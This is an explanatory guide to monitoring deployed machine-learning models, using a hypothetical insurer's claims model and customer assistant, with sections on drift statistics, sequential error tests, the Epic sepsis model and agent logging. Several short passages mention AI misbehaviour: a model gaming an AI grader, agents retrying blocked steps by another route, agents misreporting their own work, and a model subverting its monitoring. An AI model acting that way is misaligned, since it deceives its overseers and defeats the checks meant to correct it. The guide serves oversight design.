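ISO/IEC 24970, a forthcoming international standard for these logs, is meant for use with a risk management system, according to its StandICT.eu catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*. By June 2026 it had reached its final draft but had not been published, as Smith notes in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

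### From an alert to the risk register

A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it has identified, with an owner and a current decision for each. The insurer's entry for wrongful delays would list the harm, its indicators and baselines, the tolerance, the warning level and limit, the controls, the latest readings, and who accepted the remaining risk. NIST recommends recording whether the organisation has accepted each remaining risk, transferred it, or done little to reduce it. A harm that nobody can measure yet should still have an entry, marked as unmeasured, with a deadline for the owner to propose an indicator.

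By default, Azure emails an alert to the person who set up the monitor. That person may be on holiday or have left the company, and probably has no authority to restrict the model.

Microsoft also offers a way to notify other software of a breach. Its example is a process that automatically retrains and redeploys the model. For the insurer, this would replace the model before anyone had taken a baseline for the new one or decided whether the old one had harmed customers. The insurer would do better to use the same connection to open an entry in the risk register. The entry should include the indicator, its value, the number of cases behind it, the model version, the owner and a deadline for a decision.

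Not every alert belongs in the register. If a server fails, for example, the alert should page an engineer, and the register needs an entry only if the outage harmed customers. Repeated alerts about one indicator should go into the existing entry, or people will start to ignore the register. Microsoft describes its event as a change in a monitor's status, so the insurer should also test whether a breach that lasts into the next month produces a new event. The entry should stay open until its owner closes it, whatever the monitor's status.

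### When a supplier runs the model

An insurer that rents a model can't see inside it, but can still log the data it sends to the model and the answers it gets back, re-review claims and connect complaints to decisions. Most of its indicators therefore work just as well for a rented model. It is harder for the insurer to tell when the model has changed, why it gave a particular answer and how much energy it used.

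Staff can look for undisclosed changes in the supplier's system by resubmitting the same few hundred old claims every month and comparing the results. They can take these from the 5,000 claims used in the approval check, which already have correct answers. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference means the system has changed. This won't reveal changes in incoming claims, and models that write text can vary their answers without any update.

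If the rented system is a language model, a common log format can help. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines such formats. Its *Gen AI* lists fields for the name of the model that answered, the response's identifier, and the amount of text in and out. The recorded provider can be wrong because a hosting platform may pass requests to another company's model, so OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* suggests using the requested and responding model names to help identify the real system. An April 2026 copy of the project's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development", so the fields could change.

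The insurer can get the rest only from the supplier, and has most bargaining power before it signs. It should ask for:

- a version identifier with every answer, notice of updates, and time to test a new version before the old one disappears;
- the score behind each decision, if the model produces one;
- access to the supplier's logs about the insurer's claims, how long it keeps them, and a copy when the contract ends;
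- test results by group, or permission to run such tests;
- the electricity use and emissions attributable to the insurer's claims, with the method of calculation;
- prompt notice of faults, including those that other customers discover;
- a deadline for answering questions about individual decisions;
- the right to stop using the model, without a penalty, when the insurer's limit requires it.

A large supplier may refuse to share some of this information, sometimes for good reasons. Its logs may contain other people's personal data, which it can't legally share without consent. Providing only totals for the insurer's own claims would avoid much of that problem. NIST advises organisations to apply their own risk tolerance to third-party systems and to stop using those that exceed it. It also lists irregular releases, sparse documentation and incomplete change management as warning signs.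 If the insurer accepts a contract without the information it asked for, the gap belongs in the risk register.

### Reusing the data without the settings

The case for reusing existing monitoring data is strong. Several workshop participants complained to Rao and colleagues about the cost of comprehensive monitoring, and some thought that organisations might avoid it for that reason. A shared record also ensures that the figures for errors, group differences and energy all refer to the same decisions. The existing system can also show a sudden change within a day, while the labels may take weeks to arrive.

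Engineers often choose alert settings to catch outages, and the defaults in monitoring tools are not based on the harm that a particular organisation will accept. An AWS accuracy monitor sends an alert by default when accuracy falls below 80%. With that setting, the insurer would get no alert until more than 4,000 decisions a month were wrong, twice the number at its ceiling. A sample configuration from Microsoft, which customers are supposed to adapt, uses 95%. The insurer's model was 92% accurate at approval, so with that setting it would get an alert at almost every check from the first day.

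Drift settings vary just as widely. Evidently AI reports drift in a dataset when at least half of its columns have drifted. Two of the AWS replacements for Model Monitor use Evidently, but one sends an alert above 30% and the other above 5%. If a fifth of the insurer's inputs drifted, only the tool with the 5% threshold would send an alert. Evidently's drift check also ignores empty values. If half of all claims suddenly arrived without a repair estimate, it would compare only the remaining estimates, so the insurer would need a separate check for missing data.

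The insurer should keep the data from approval as a fixed reference. Azure's standard set-up compares new data with recent production data, so it may never flag a gradual change. If customers become slightly younger every month, for example, each month will look much like the one before. Evidently AI's *How to choose a reference dataset in ML monitoring* notes that a reference set can also generate test conditions automatically. This saves work, but any fault in the reference data then becomes part of what counts as normal.

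Fragmented logs can cancel out much of the saving. The model may run on one cloud, the payment rules on another and the complaints desk on software from a third company. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. A claim number can link these records only if every system stores it. The systems may also delete records on different schedules. An engineer investigating an outage rarely needs logs more than a few weeks old, but a customer may complain months after the decision.

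The most serious danger is that the insurer measures only what it already logs. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. An insurer could have response times for every second of the year and no figures for group B. Working from the list of harms reduces this danger, provided every gap in the table has an owner and a deadline. The insurer could also spend some of the money saved through reuse on re-reviewing more claims, because no monitoring tool will supply the missing labels.

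## Detecting a rise in errors

Labels arrive late, so staff have to start with evidence only loosely connected to errors and replace it with labels as they come in.

### Changes in inputs and scores

The usual measure of a change in a model's inputs or scores is the population stability index (PSI). Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, describe how banks use it to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones behind a credit model. An analyst sorts cases into bands, for example by suspicion score, and compares each band's share at approval (q) with its share now (p):

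PSI = sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

No band's contribution can be negative, so movements in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose the insurer's scores change like this:

| Suspicion score | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |

The total PSI is about 0.09. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software, treats 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as a severe one, so an alert set at either value would not trigger. Yet the number of highly suspicious claims has doubled, from 2,000 to 4,000 a month. If the model sends all of them to investigation, the investigators' workload has doubled too.

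Potgieter and colleagues trace such cut-offs to a 1994 text by Lewis, who used 0.10 and 0.25 in an example. The cut-offs don't depend on the number of cases. In one simulation with 50 cases in ten equal bands, the index reached 0.25 in about 24% of trials even though the population hadn't changed. With 500 cases and a real, moderate shift, it reached 0.25 in 0.03% of trials.

An ordinary significance test has the opposite problem, because with many cases it flags even tiny changes. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution, and with three bands any result above about 6 is significant at the 5% level. The insurer's result is about 1,750, but with 20,000 claims an index of just 0.0003 would also be significant. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any band has moved by more than an amount chosen in advance. If the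 insurer allowed 5 percentage points, it would investigate, because the top band has moved by 10.

Analysts should also check how their software handles empty bands. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), the index becomes infinite when a band has cases in one sample and none in the other. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues give skips bands with no current cases. If the insurer's shares became 65%, 35% and 0%, that formula would give an index of only about 0.01, even though the top band was empty.

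The reference sample should stay fixed, because a sample that absorbs new cases soon fills up with changed cases. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) keep the reference fixed and correct for using it repeatedly. They also prove that a fixed reference limits the power of any method that makes no assumptions about the data's distribution. The insurer therefore can't make up for a small approval sample by monitoring more claims.

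None of these methods can show whether a change is harmful. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) took a model trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Moving the digits within the image seemed the mildest distortion to a human viewer, but it was the only one that consistently reduced the model's accuracy.

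### Estimating errors from the model's confidence

If the model outputs a probability, the insurer can estimate the error rate without labels. Suppose the model gives a claim a 5% chance of deserving investigation and pays it. If that probability is right, the payment has a 5% chance of being a mistake. Likewise, sending a claim that scores 90% to investigation has a 10% chance of being a wrongful delay. The average of these chances over all 20,000 claims is an estimate of the error rate, available on the day of the decisions.

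The estimate is good if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims it scores at 90% deserve investigation. It can then reveal some of the harm from a change in inputs. For example, the estimated error rate rises if more claims score close to the cut-off.

The estimate fails when the relation between a claim's details and the correct answer changes, as it did when manufacturers put sensors in bumpers and high repair bills became normal. Suppose 1,000 claims a month have such a bill and score 90%, so the estimate counts 100 of them as wrongful delays. If only 40% of these claims now deserve investigation, 600 are wrongful delays. The overall error rate has risen from 8% to 10.5%, above the insurer's ceiling, but the estimate remains at 8% because the scores haven't changed.

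Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this weakness circular because the method becomes unreliable when people need it most. The estimates usually make the model look better than it is.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that depends less on calibration, because it uses uncertainty only to separate likely mistakes from likely correct answers. The method is designed for models that keep adjusting themselves to new data, and it compares the changing model's errors with those of the original. The insurer could use the same comparison for a model that retrains itself.

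The method's guarantee against false alarms still depends on an assumption about how well uncertainty identifies mistakes, which nobody can check without labels. That assumption could fail if the model became unsure about many phone claims but still got them right. The method would probably miss the bumper claims, because confident mistakes don't raise its estimate of the error rate.

### A fraud study with delayed labels

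Solozobov tested label-free monitoring on a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, covering 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then monitored its scores, inputs and uncertainty in five later periods, adding artificial changes that grew from one period to the next.

| Artificial change | Periods in which the monitors detected it | Model's F1 score in the last period |
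|---|---|---|
| None | (comparison) | 0.142 |
| Noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise in inputs, and some labels flipped | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Some fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The F1 score combines the share of fraud a model catches with the share of its fraud flags that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1. The monitors did not detect the relabelling, which lowered F1 the most. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the relabelling made recorded fraud much rarer, which lowers F1 by itself.

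The zero was certain in advance because the monitors used only inputs and model outputs. Solozobov had changed neither, so the readings had to be identical. The study illustrates a logical limit more than it measures how often real monitors fail.

The perfect detection of input changes is also less impressive than it looks. In the first period, the noise the monitors detected was harmless, since the model's F1 was 0.179 with it and 0.178 without it. A change also counted as detected when a combined reading was more than 0.05 below the reading for the same period without the artificial change, a comparison that a real operator never has.

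Solozobov also simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days, in which no labels arrive. A score for the quality of the available evidence fell below the study's threshold after about 32 days, even without drift. That figure depends on how quickly the formula assumes old evidence loses value, so it is not a general deadline. A sounder practical rule is to check true labels at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence that the organisation can tolerate. For the insurer, that means continuing to re-review 500 claims a month even when every chart is flat.

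### Working with late labels

Labels for card fraud typically take days or weeks, and labels for insurance claims can take months or years, according to Solozobov. The insurer's random re-review is faster because staff don't have to wait for a claim to run its course, but any delay still adds to the detection time. If reviewers take six weeks, a problem that needs four months of labelled claims will take five and a half months to detect.

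Results from investigations that finish early are a poor substitute for complete results, because easy cases tend to close first. If analysts judge March's claims by the investigations closed by mid-April, they should compare them with February's claims as they stood in mid-March. Comparing them with February's final figures, which include the difficult cases, would make March look better than it was.

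Another option is to track an outcome that arrives sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival, which a hospital could check against survival at five days. The insurer could track how many flagged claims an investigator clears after one phone call. It would need to check regularly that this figure still rises and falls with the final results.

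### A sequential test against the baseline

Once labels arrive, the insurer can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that ignores changes in inputs unless they raise the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. It works like this:

1. Use the approval sample to calculate an upper bound on the baseline error rate.
2. Add the tolerance. The result is the alarm line.
3. As labels arrive, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since launch.
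4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the alarm line.

An alarm means the evidence of a breach is strong enough to act on. It is a false alarm if the true error rate is still within tolerance. The test compares a high estimate of the baseline error rate with a low estimate of the current one, so chance alone will rarely trigger an alarm.

The test does not assume any particular kind of change, and the claims may keep changing while it runs. However, the loss from each decision must have a maximum. The insurer can assign a loss of 1 to every wrong decision and 0 to every right one, or it can assign a loss of 1 to wrongly delaying a house fire claim and 0.1 to wrongly delaying a windscreen claim. The calculations below treat all errors equally.

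In the approval check, staff found errors in 8% of 5,000 claims, but the true baseline could be higher. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded values, gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of claims and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. If the insurer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and splits it equally between the two bounds, δ is 2.5%. The margin is then 1.9 points, and the alarm line is 8 + 1.9 + 2 = 11.9%.

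Suppose the error rate has been 15% since launch. The estimate from labelled claims also has a margin of error, which must fall below 3.1 points before the lower bound exceeds 11.9%. If the insurer checks only once, this takes about 1,950 labelled claims, or four months at 500 a month. Even then, the chance of an alarm is only about one in two, because about half of all samples would contain fewer errors than expected. Over those four months, the model would make 12,000 wrong decisions, 4,000 more than the ceiling allows.

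### Looking more than once

Staff will look at the results every month, and each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the true error rate were exactly at the limit the test allows, and each month's new sample had a 2.5% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 26%. Podkopaev and Ramdas took a conventional bound set to fail 10% of the time and recalculated it as new data arrived. Its failure rate soon exceeded 10%.

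Podkopaev and Ramdas's test is anytime-valid: its false-alarm guarantee holds however often anyone checks the results. This requires a wider margin, which delays the alarm. A crude version would divide the 2.5% among all future checks, giving later months smaller and smaller shares. If those shares shrink with the square of the month's number, Hoeffding's inequality would need about ten months to detect the 15% error rate instead of four. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that dividing the 2.5% this way wastes evidence because it ignores how much consecutive checks have in common, and that bounds designed for repeated checking do better.

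### Getting an alarm sooner

Much of the four-month wait comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded loss and so doesn't take into account that most decisions are right. Exact binomial bounds, which suit a simple count of right and wrong decisions, put the true baseline at no more than about 8.8% and so lower the alarm line to about 10.8%. To detect a 15% error rate in a single look, the insurer would then need fewer than 300 labelled claims, less than a month's sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found in simulations that bounds which adapt to the variation in the data detected harmful changes more often and with fewer labels. An anytime-valid version needs more labels than a single look with equally tight bounds, but the choice of bound can matter more than the number of looks.

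The insurer can also set the ceiling at exactly 10% instead of 2 points above an uncertain baseline. It then needs no margin for the baseline, so the alarm line drops to 10%. Even with Hoeffding's inequality, a single check would need only about 600 labelled claims. But if the true baseline was already 8.7%, the model has less room to deteriorate than managers thought.

Another approach makes better use of a small number of labels. A second model guesses the missing labels, and the monitor uses the real ones to correct the resulting error estimate (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*). Suppose the second model's labels give an error rate of 11% on the insurer's 19,500 unreviewed claims. On the 500 reviewed claims, its labels give 10%, but people found 15%. Adding the 5-point difference raises the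 estimate for the unreviewed claims to 16%.

The false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how bad the second model is, but a bad model won't speed up detection. The guarantee also requires the reviewed claims to be a random sample. In tests on images, text and telecommunications, Zhang and colleagues got alarms earlier than they did using true labels alone.

### When good months hide bad ones

An average since launch can hide a recent problem, and the longer a model has worked well, the more slowly the average reveals one. Suppose the insurer's model has an error rate of 8% for twelve months and then jumps to 15%. After k bad months, the average is (12 × 8 + 15k) / (12 + k). It takes about five months to pass 10%, and by then the model has made 5,000 more wrong decisions than the ceiling allows. It takes more than 15 months to pass the 11.9% alarm line, even before any margin is added for the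 labelled claims.

The simplest remedy is to measure errors over only a recent window, such as the last three months. Three months after errors rise, the window no longer includes any data from before the rise. A short window holds fewer labels, though, so only a larger rise in errors will trigger an alarm. Staff also test the data again with each new window, and they have to account for these repeated tests in the false-alarm rate.

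The insurer can avoid choosing a single window by starting a new test every month, keeping the old ones running, and raising an alarm when any of them does. The newest tests have no good months to dilute a sudden jump, and evidence of a slow rise can build up in the older ones. The guarantee becomes weaker, because a procedure that keeps starting tests will eventually raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ, which is 20 months with a new test each month and a δ of 5%.

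Change-point methods look for when performance changed. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) compares a range of plausible error rates calculated forwards from the start with one calculated backwards from the present. If the two ranges don't overlap, the method signals that the error rate has changed. It detects larger increases sooner. In its basic form, it counts any increase as harmful, so the insurer would still have to check whether the new rate exceeds its tolerance.

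### Betting against the model

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the error rate at each point in time is below a ceiling, rather than whether the average since launch is. Their method treats evidence as winnings from a series of bets. In a simple version for the insurer's 10% ceiling, an imaginary account starts at 1, and staff multiply it by 1.45 for each re-reviewed claim the model got wrong and by 0.95 for each one it got right.

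At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bets are fair. At lower rates, they lose money on average. In both cases, the chance that the account ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the insurer can raise an alarm at 20 and keep the risk of a false alarm within that limit. If the error rate is 15%, the account should pass 20 after about 250 claims, or about two weeks of re-review.

Good months can delay the alarm here too. With these fixed multipliers, the account would shrink to almost nothing over twelve months at 8%, and would then take about 18 months at 15% to trigger an alarm. Timans and colleagues let the size of each bet depend on earlier results, which can limit the losses. The insurer could also open a new account every month, with the same weaker guarantee as other restarts.

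Timans and colleagues run a separate account for each possible cut-off. When one account triggers an alarm, the insurer can check whether another cut-off is still acceptable. If every account triggers one, moving the cut-off won't help and the model needs a bigger change. The guarantee applies to each cut-off separately, so it doesn't cover a manager who switches every month to whichever cut-off currently looks best.

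### When decisions change the labels

All these tests assume that the labels are right, but the model's decisions can affect them. Investigators label only the claims the model flags, so their results won't get worse if fraudsters learn to submit claims that the model approves for immediate payment.

Investigating a claim can also change its outcome. A customer who exaggerated a loss might withdraw the claim on learning of the investigation. If staff then record the case as "no fraud found", the correct decision to investigate is counted as a wrongful delay. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine. When clinicians respond to a prediction and prevent the bad outcome, the prediction looks wrong. A useful model can therefore appear to get worse as people act on its predictions.

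The effect can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because an investigator who knows that the model flagged a claim may search harder and treat a small inconsistency as fraud.

The random re-review also covers paid claims. Hiding the model's score and decision from reviewers reduces the pressure to agree with the model. For withdrawn claims, reviewers should judge the evidence available when the model decided and ignore how the case ended.

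A paper review will still miss fraud that only a full investigation could reveal. The insurer could pay a few randomly chosen low-scoring claims as usual and investigate them afterwards. It might not recover the money if it finds fraud, but it would learn what the model misses without making honest customers wait.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case of a deployed model performing worse than its buyers expected comes from American hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, released a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own institution. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. AUC is the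 chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing would achieve 0.5.

Epic's own figures were 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the model also missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and frequently raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

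Part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. A researcher quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* didn't consider Epic's analysis wrong, but objected to defining sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team had also excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Those scores can make a model look accurate even though they come too late to help.

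Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. The model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These differences don't prove that the model deteriorated after launch, because it may never have worked well in some of these hospitals. A buyer therefore needs a baseline from its own cases, with its own definition of a correct answer.

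Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits.

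Most of its alerts were still false. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The cut-off score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a cut-off chosen at one hospital could work badly at another.

The same feedback from decisions to labels may make the new results look somewhat too good. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, and that all four sites had already used alerts from the first version. They would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals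 used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

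## Checking models that write text or act as agents

Suppose the insurer also runs an assistant, built on a rented language model, that answers customers' questions about their claims. A decision to pay or investigate a claim is either right or wrong, but the assistant's answer can be accurate and polite but omit a fact the customer needed. The assistant sometimes works as an agent, meaning that it carries out a series of actions by itself, such as looking up a policy, asking a garage for an estimate and updating the claim.

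Many different replies to "When will I be paid?" would be acceptable, so the insurer has no list of correct answers to check them against. The same question can also get a good reply one day and a bad one the next. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), which tests how well models interpret scientific images, ran each of 161 tasks three times. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them, or 64%. Running each task once would make a model look more dependable than it is.

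Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, a 20-step task will fail about 18% of the time.

### When the supplier changes the model

The supplier can replace the model while the insurer's own software stays the same. A new model that is better overall can still be worse in a way that matters to customers, for example by guessing more often when it doesn't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, its "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

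The rates below come from a revised version of the test, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
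| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index. Correct answers rose from 48% to 58%, but wrong answers also rose, from about 2 to about 5 per 100 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher overall than GPT-6 Astra and cost 20% less, but it guessed more often. An insurer that switched from Argon to GPT-6.2 Astra would replace a model that rarely guesses with one that usually does.

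These are general knowledge questions, so the rates don't predict how often the insurer's assistant will be wrong, especially if it can look up the policy. They do show that a baseline measured on one model is a poor guide to its replacement. Replacing a model can also change how often key facts are left out, which a check for false statements alone would miss. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on a set of questions about software code because it left out key facts more often.

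The same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted copies of six models with downloadable weights against copies that the firm ran itself, and found that 24 were significantly less accurate. Some hosts had capped the length of the output, which cut the model off before it reached an answer. One cap reduced a model's score on a set of science questions from 63.6% to 7.6%. Other hosts changed the format of the instructions that a model sends to other software, for example by turning booking references from text into numbers. At the insurer, this could turn claim 00417 into claim 417.

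The insurer can detect some of these faults by logging the length of each answer, why it ended, and any failed request. But Artificial Analysis found no visible reason why one of the copies was weaker, so logs aren't enough. As with a rented claims model, the insurer should also resubmit a fixed set of test questions regularly and before any announced change, running each one several times because answers vary. When Artificial Analysis went from 10 to 25 runs per question on a 25-question test, the average margin of error fell from 4.7 to 2.6 points, though more runs don't make the 25 questions more representative.

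The insurer should therefore record any change of model or host in the risk register and measure a new baseline before it relies on the old limits. Suppliers sometimes withdraw an update, as OpenAI did with a version of GPT-4o in 2025, so the model can change twice within days.

The insurer also needs a new baseline when it changes the test. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its guessing test, most models' scores fell, although no model had got worse. The simplest precaution is to grade the same outputs with the old and new tests and record the difference.

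### Sampling and grading the messages

Since there is no single correct reply, reviewers need a checklist. A message counts as wrong if it misstates the facts of the claim, promises something the policy doesn't cover, or leaves out a deadline or the right to appeal, even if it is well written.

The insurer then draws a random sample of all messages to estimate the error rate. It also draws a risk-weighted sample, with extra messages from situations where a mistake would do the most harm, such as when a claim is refused or a customer mentions an illness. Random sampling alone can easily miss a rare but serious fault. If one message in 200 reveals another customer's details, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing no such message.

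As with labels from appeals, adding the extra messages to the random ones would distort the error rate. Suppose people find 27 mistakes in 300 random messages (9%) and 30 mistakes in 150 extra messages about refused claims (20%). Pooling the samples would give about 13%, which is too high because messages about refused claims are overrepresented. To use both samples, analysts can give each message a weight that reflects its chance of selection.

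People can't read every message, so a second language model does most of the grading. It gets the checklist, the claim record and the policy, and marks each message right or wrong. People grade a small random sample of the same messages without seeing the model's verdicts. According to Rao and colleagues, how to balance automated grading against human checks is still an open question.

### Correcting the grader's figure

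Suppose the grader marks 6% of 10,000 random messages as wrong. On another 300 random messages, which people also check, it marks 5% as wrong but people find 9%. The insurer can correct the grader's figure in the same way as the error estimate for unreviewed claims, by adding the 4-point difference:

6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%

The best estimate is therefore 1,000 wrong messages among the 10,000, not 600.

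The 4-point difference is a net figure and can hide larger disagreements. The grader flagged 15 of the 300 messages and people flagged 27. If only 12 messages were on both lists, the grader missed 15 bad messages and wrongly flagged three good ones. In that case, random sampling would typically shift the corrected estimate by about 1.4 points either way, so the true error rate probably lies between 7% and 13%. An estimate from the 300 human checks alone would typically be off by about 1.7 points. Matching the corrected estimate's precision without a grader would take about 410 human checks, so the 10,000 automated verdicts save people only about 110 checks, though a more accurate grader would save more.

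The insurer can't keep reusing the 4-point correction, because a new model may make mistakes that the grader is worse at spotting. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is one commentator's impression. If the grader's figure fell to 3% after an update while people still found 9% wrong, adding the old 4 points would give 7%, and the update would wrongly look like an improvement. Training the assistant on the grader's verdicts could also make its mistakes harder for the grader to spot.

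### Turning the correction into an alarm

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, repeats this correction in every round of monitoring. In each round, it calculates:

estimated error rate = η × G + (H − η × g)

G is the error rate the grader measures on messages that people haven't checked. H is the error rate people find on the messages they have checked, and g is the rate the grader measures on those same messages. η (eta) sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. With the insurer's figures, the estimate is 10% when η is 1, as before, 9.5% when η is 0.5, and 9% when η is 0 and the grader has no influence.

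None of these choices biases the estimate, but a good choice makes it less noisy. The method picks η based on how closely the grader agreed with the true labels in earlier rounds. It can't use the current round, because tuning η to the results it is about to correct would break the guarantee against false alarms.

The method then applies the anytime-valid test described earlier to these corrected estimates instead of to a simple count of errors. Because the correction can push a single round's estimate below 0% or above 100%, the test has to allow for a wider range of values. If the grader is poor, the wider range can outweigh the benefit of the correction and delay the alarm.

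#### The language-model experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, using questions from five published collections. Each step supplied one answer with a true label and 15 with only a grader's label. From step 200, they introduced harder questions that a larger model had failed to answer correctly. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280.

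The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, while a test that used only the true labels raised one at about step 530. The grader therefore shortened the delay after the breach from 250 steps to 220, or by about an eighth. The new method's alarm still came 300 steps after the questions became harder.

Better graders led to earlier alarms. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five graders and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1 instead of tuned, the weakest grader's alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with true labels alone.

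A test on increasingly noisy images also compared the method with the label-free monitoring of Schirmer and colleagues. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and monitoring with true labels alone raised one at about step 800. The label-free method raised none during the test.

The results are encouraging but modest, and the conditions were easier than the insurer's. The questions had known answers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when reviewers disagree about whether a message is good enough. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, with 20% allotted to monitoring after launch. By the researchers' approximation, cutting that 20% to 4% would double the delay for a model that is bad from the start.

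Each round, the method needs true labels for some of the messages sent in that round. If the insurer's reviewers check 300 messages a month, they produce about ten labels a day. Weekly rounds would be safer than daily ones, because a public holiday could leave a daily round with no labels.

### What to record about an agent

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. The insurer's assistant might update the correct claim after opening three other customers' files to find it. Reviewers therefore need a record of the agent's actions as well as its final message.

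| Record | What to include | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The request, and what the agent has permission to read, change or send | Whether its actions stayed within those permissions |
| Actions | The software it used, the values it sent, the time and the result | Right customer, right claim, right amount |
| Approvals | Who approved a step, and how long they took | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the request |
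| Stopped steps | What a person or a control blocked, and why | Whether the agent tried again by another route |
| Reversed steps | What staff undid, and when | Harm to the customer before the reversal |
| Versions | The model, its instructions and its tools | Changes since the baseline |

Every entry needs a claim number and a number that identifies the run, which is one attempt at a task from start to finish. A run can still be hard to reconstruct. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, communication delays between systems make it impossible to record the state of all the agents at the same moment. Rao and colleagues also say that the identifiers that would link actions to a particular agent are neither standardised nor mature.

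Records of an agent's actions should come from the systems it acts on, and the agent should be unable to change them. The agent's own summary of its work is just more generated text. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how to tell whether a model is trying to subvert its monitoring. A log in the payments system would at least show whether money moved, whatever the agent reported.

Like overrides, stopped and reversed steps are useful indicators, but staff need to find out why either rate has changed. More stopped steps could mean that the agent is attempting things it shouldn't or that its permissions are too narrow for the job. The number of reversals also understates the harm, because staff can't reverse some steps, such as sending a letter that the customer has already read.

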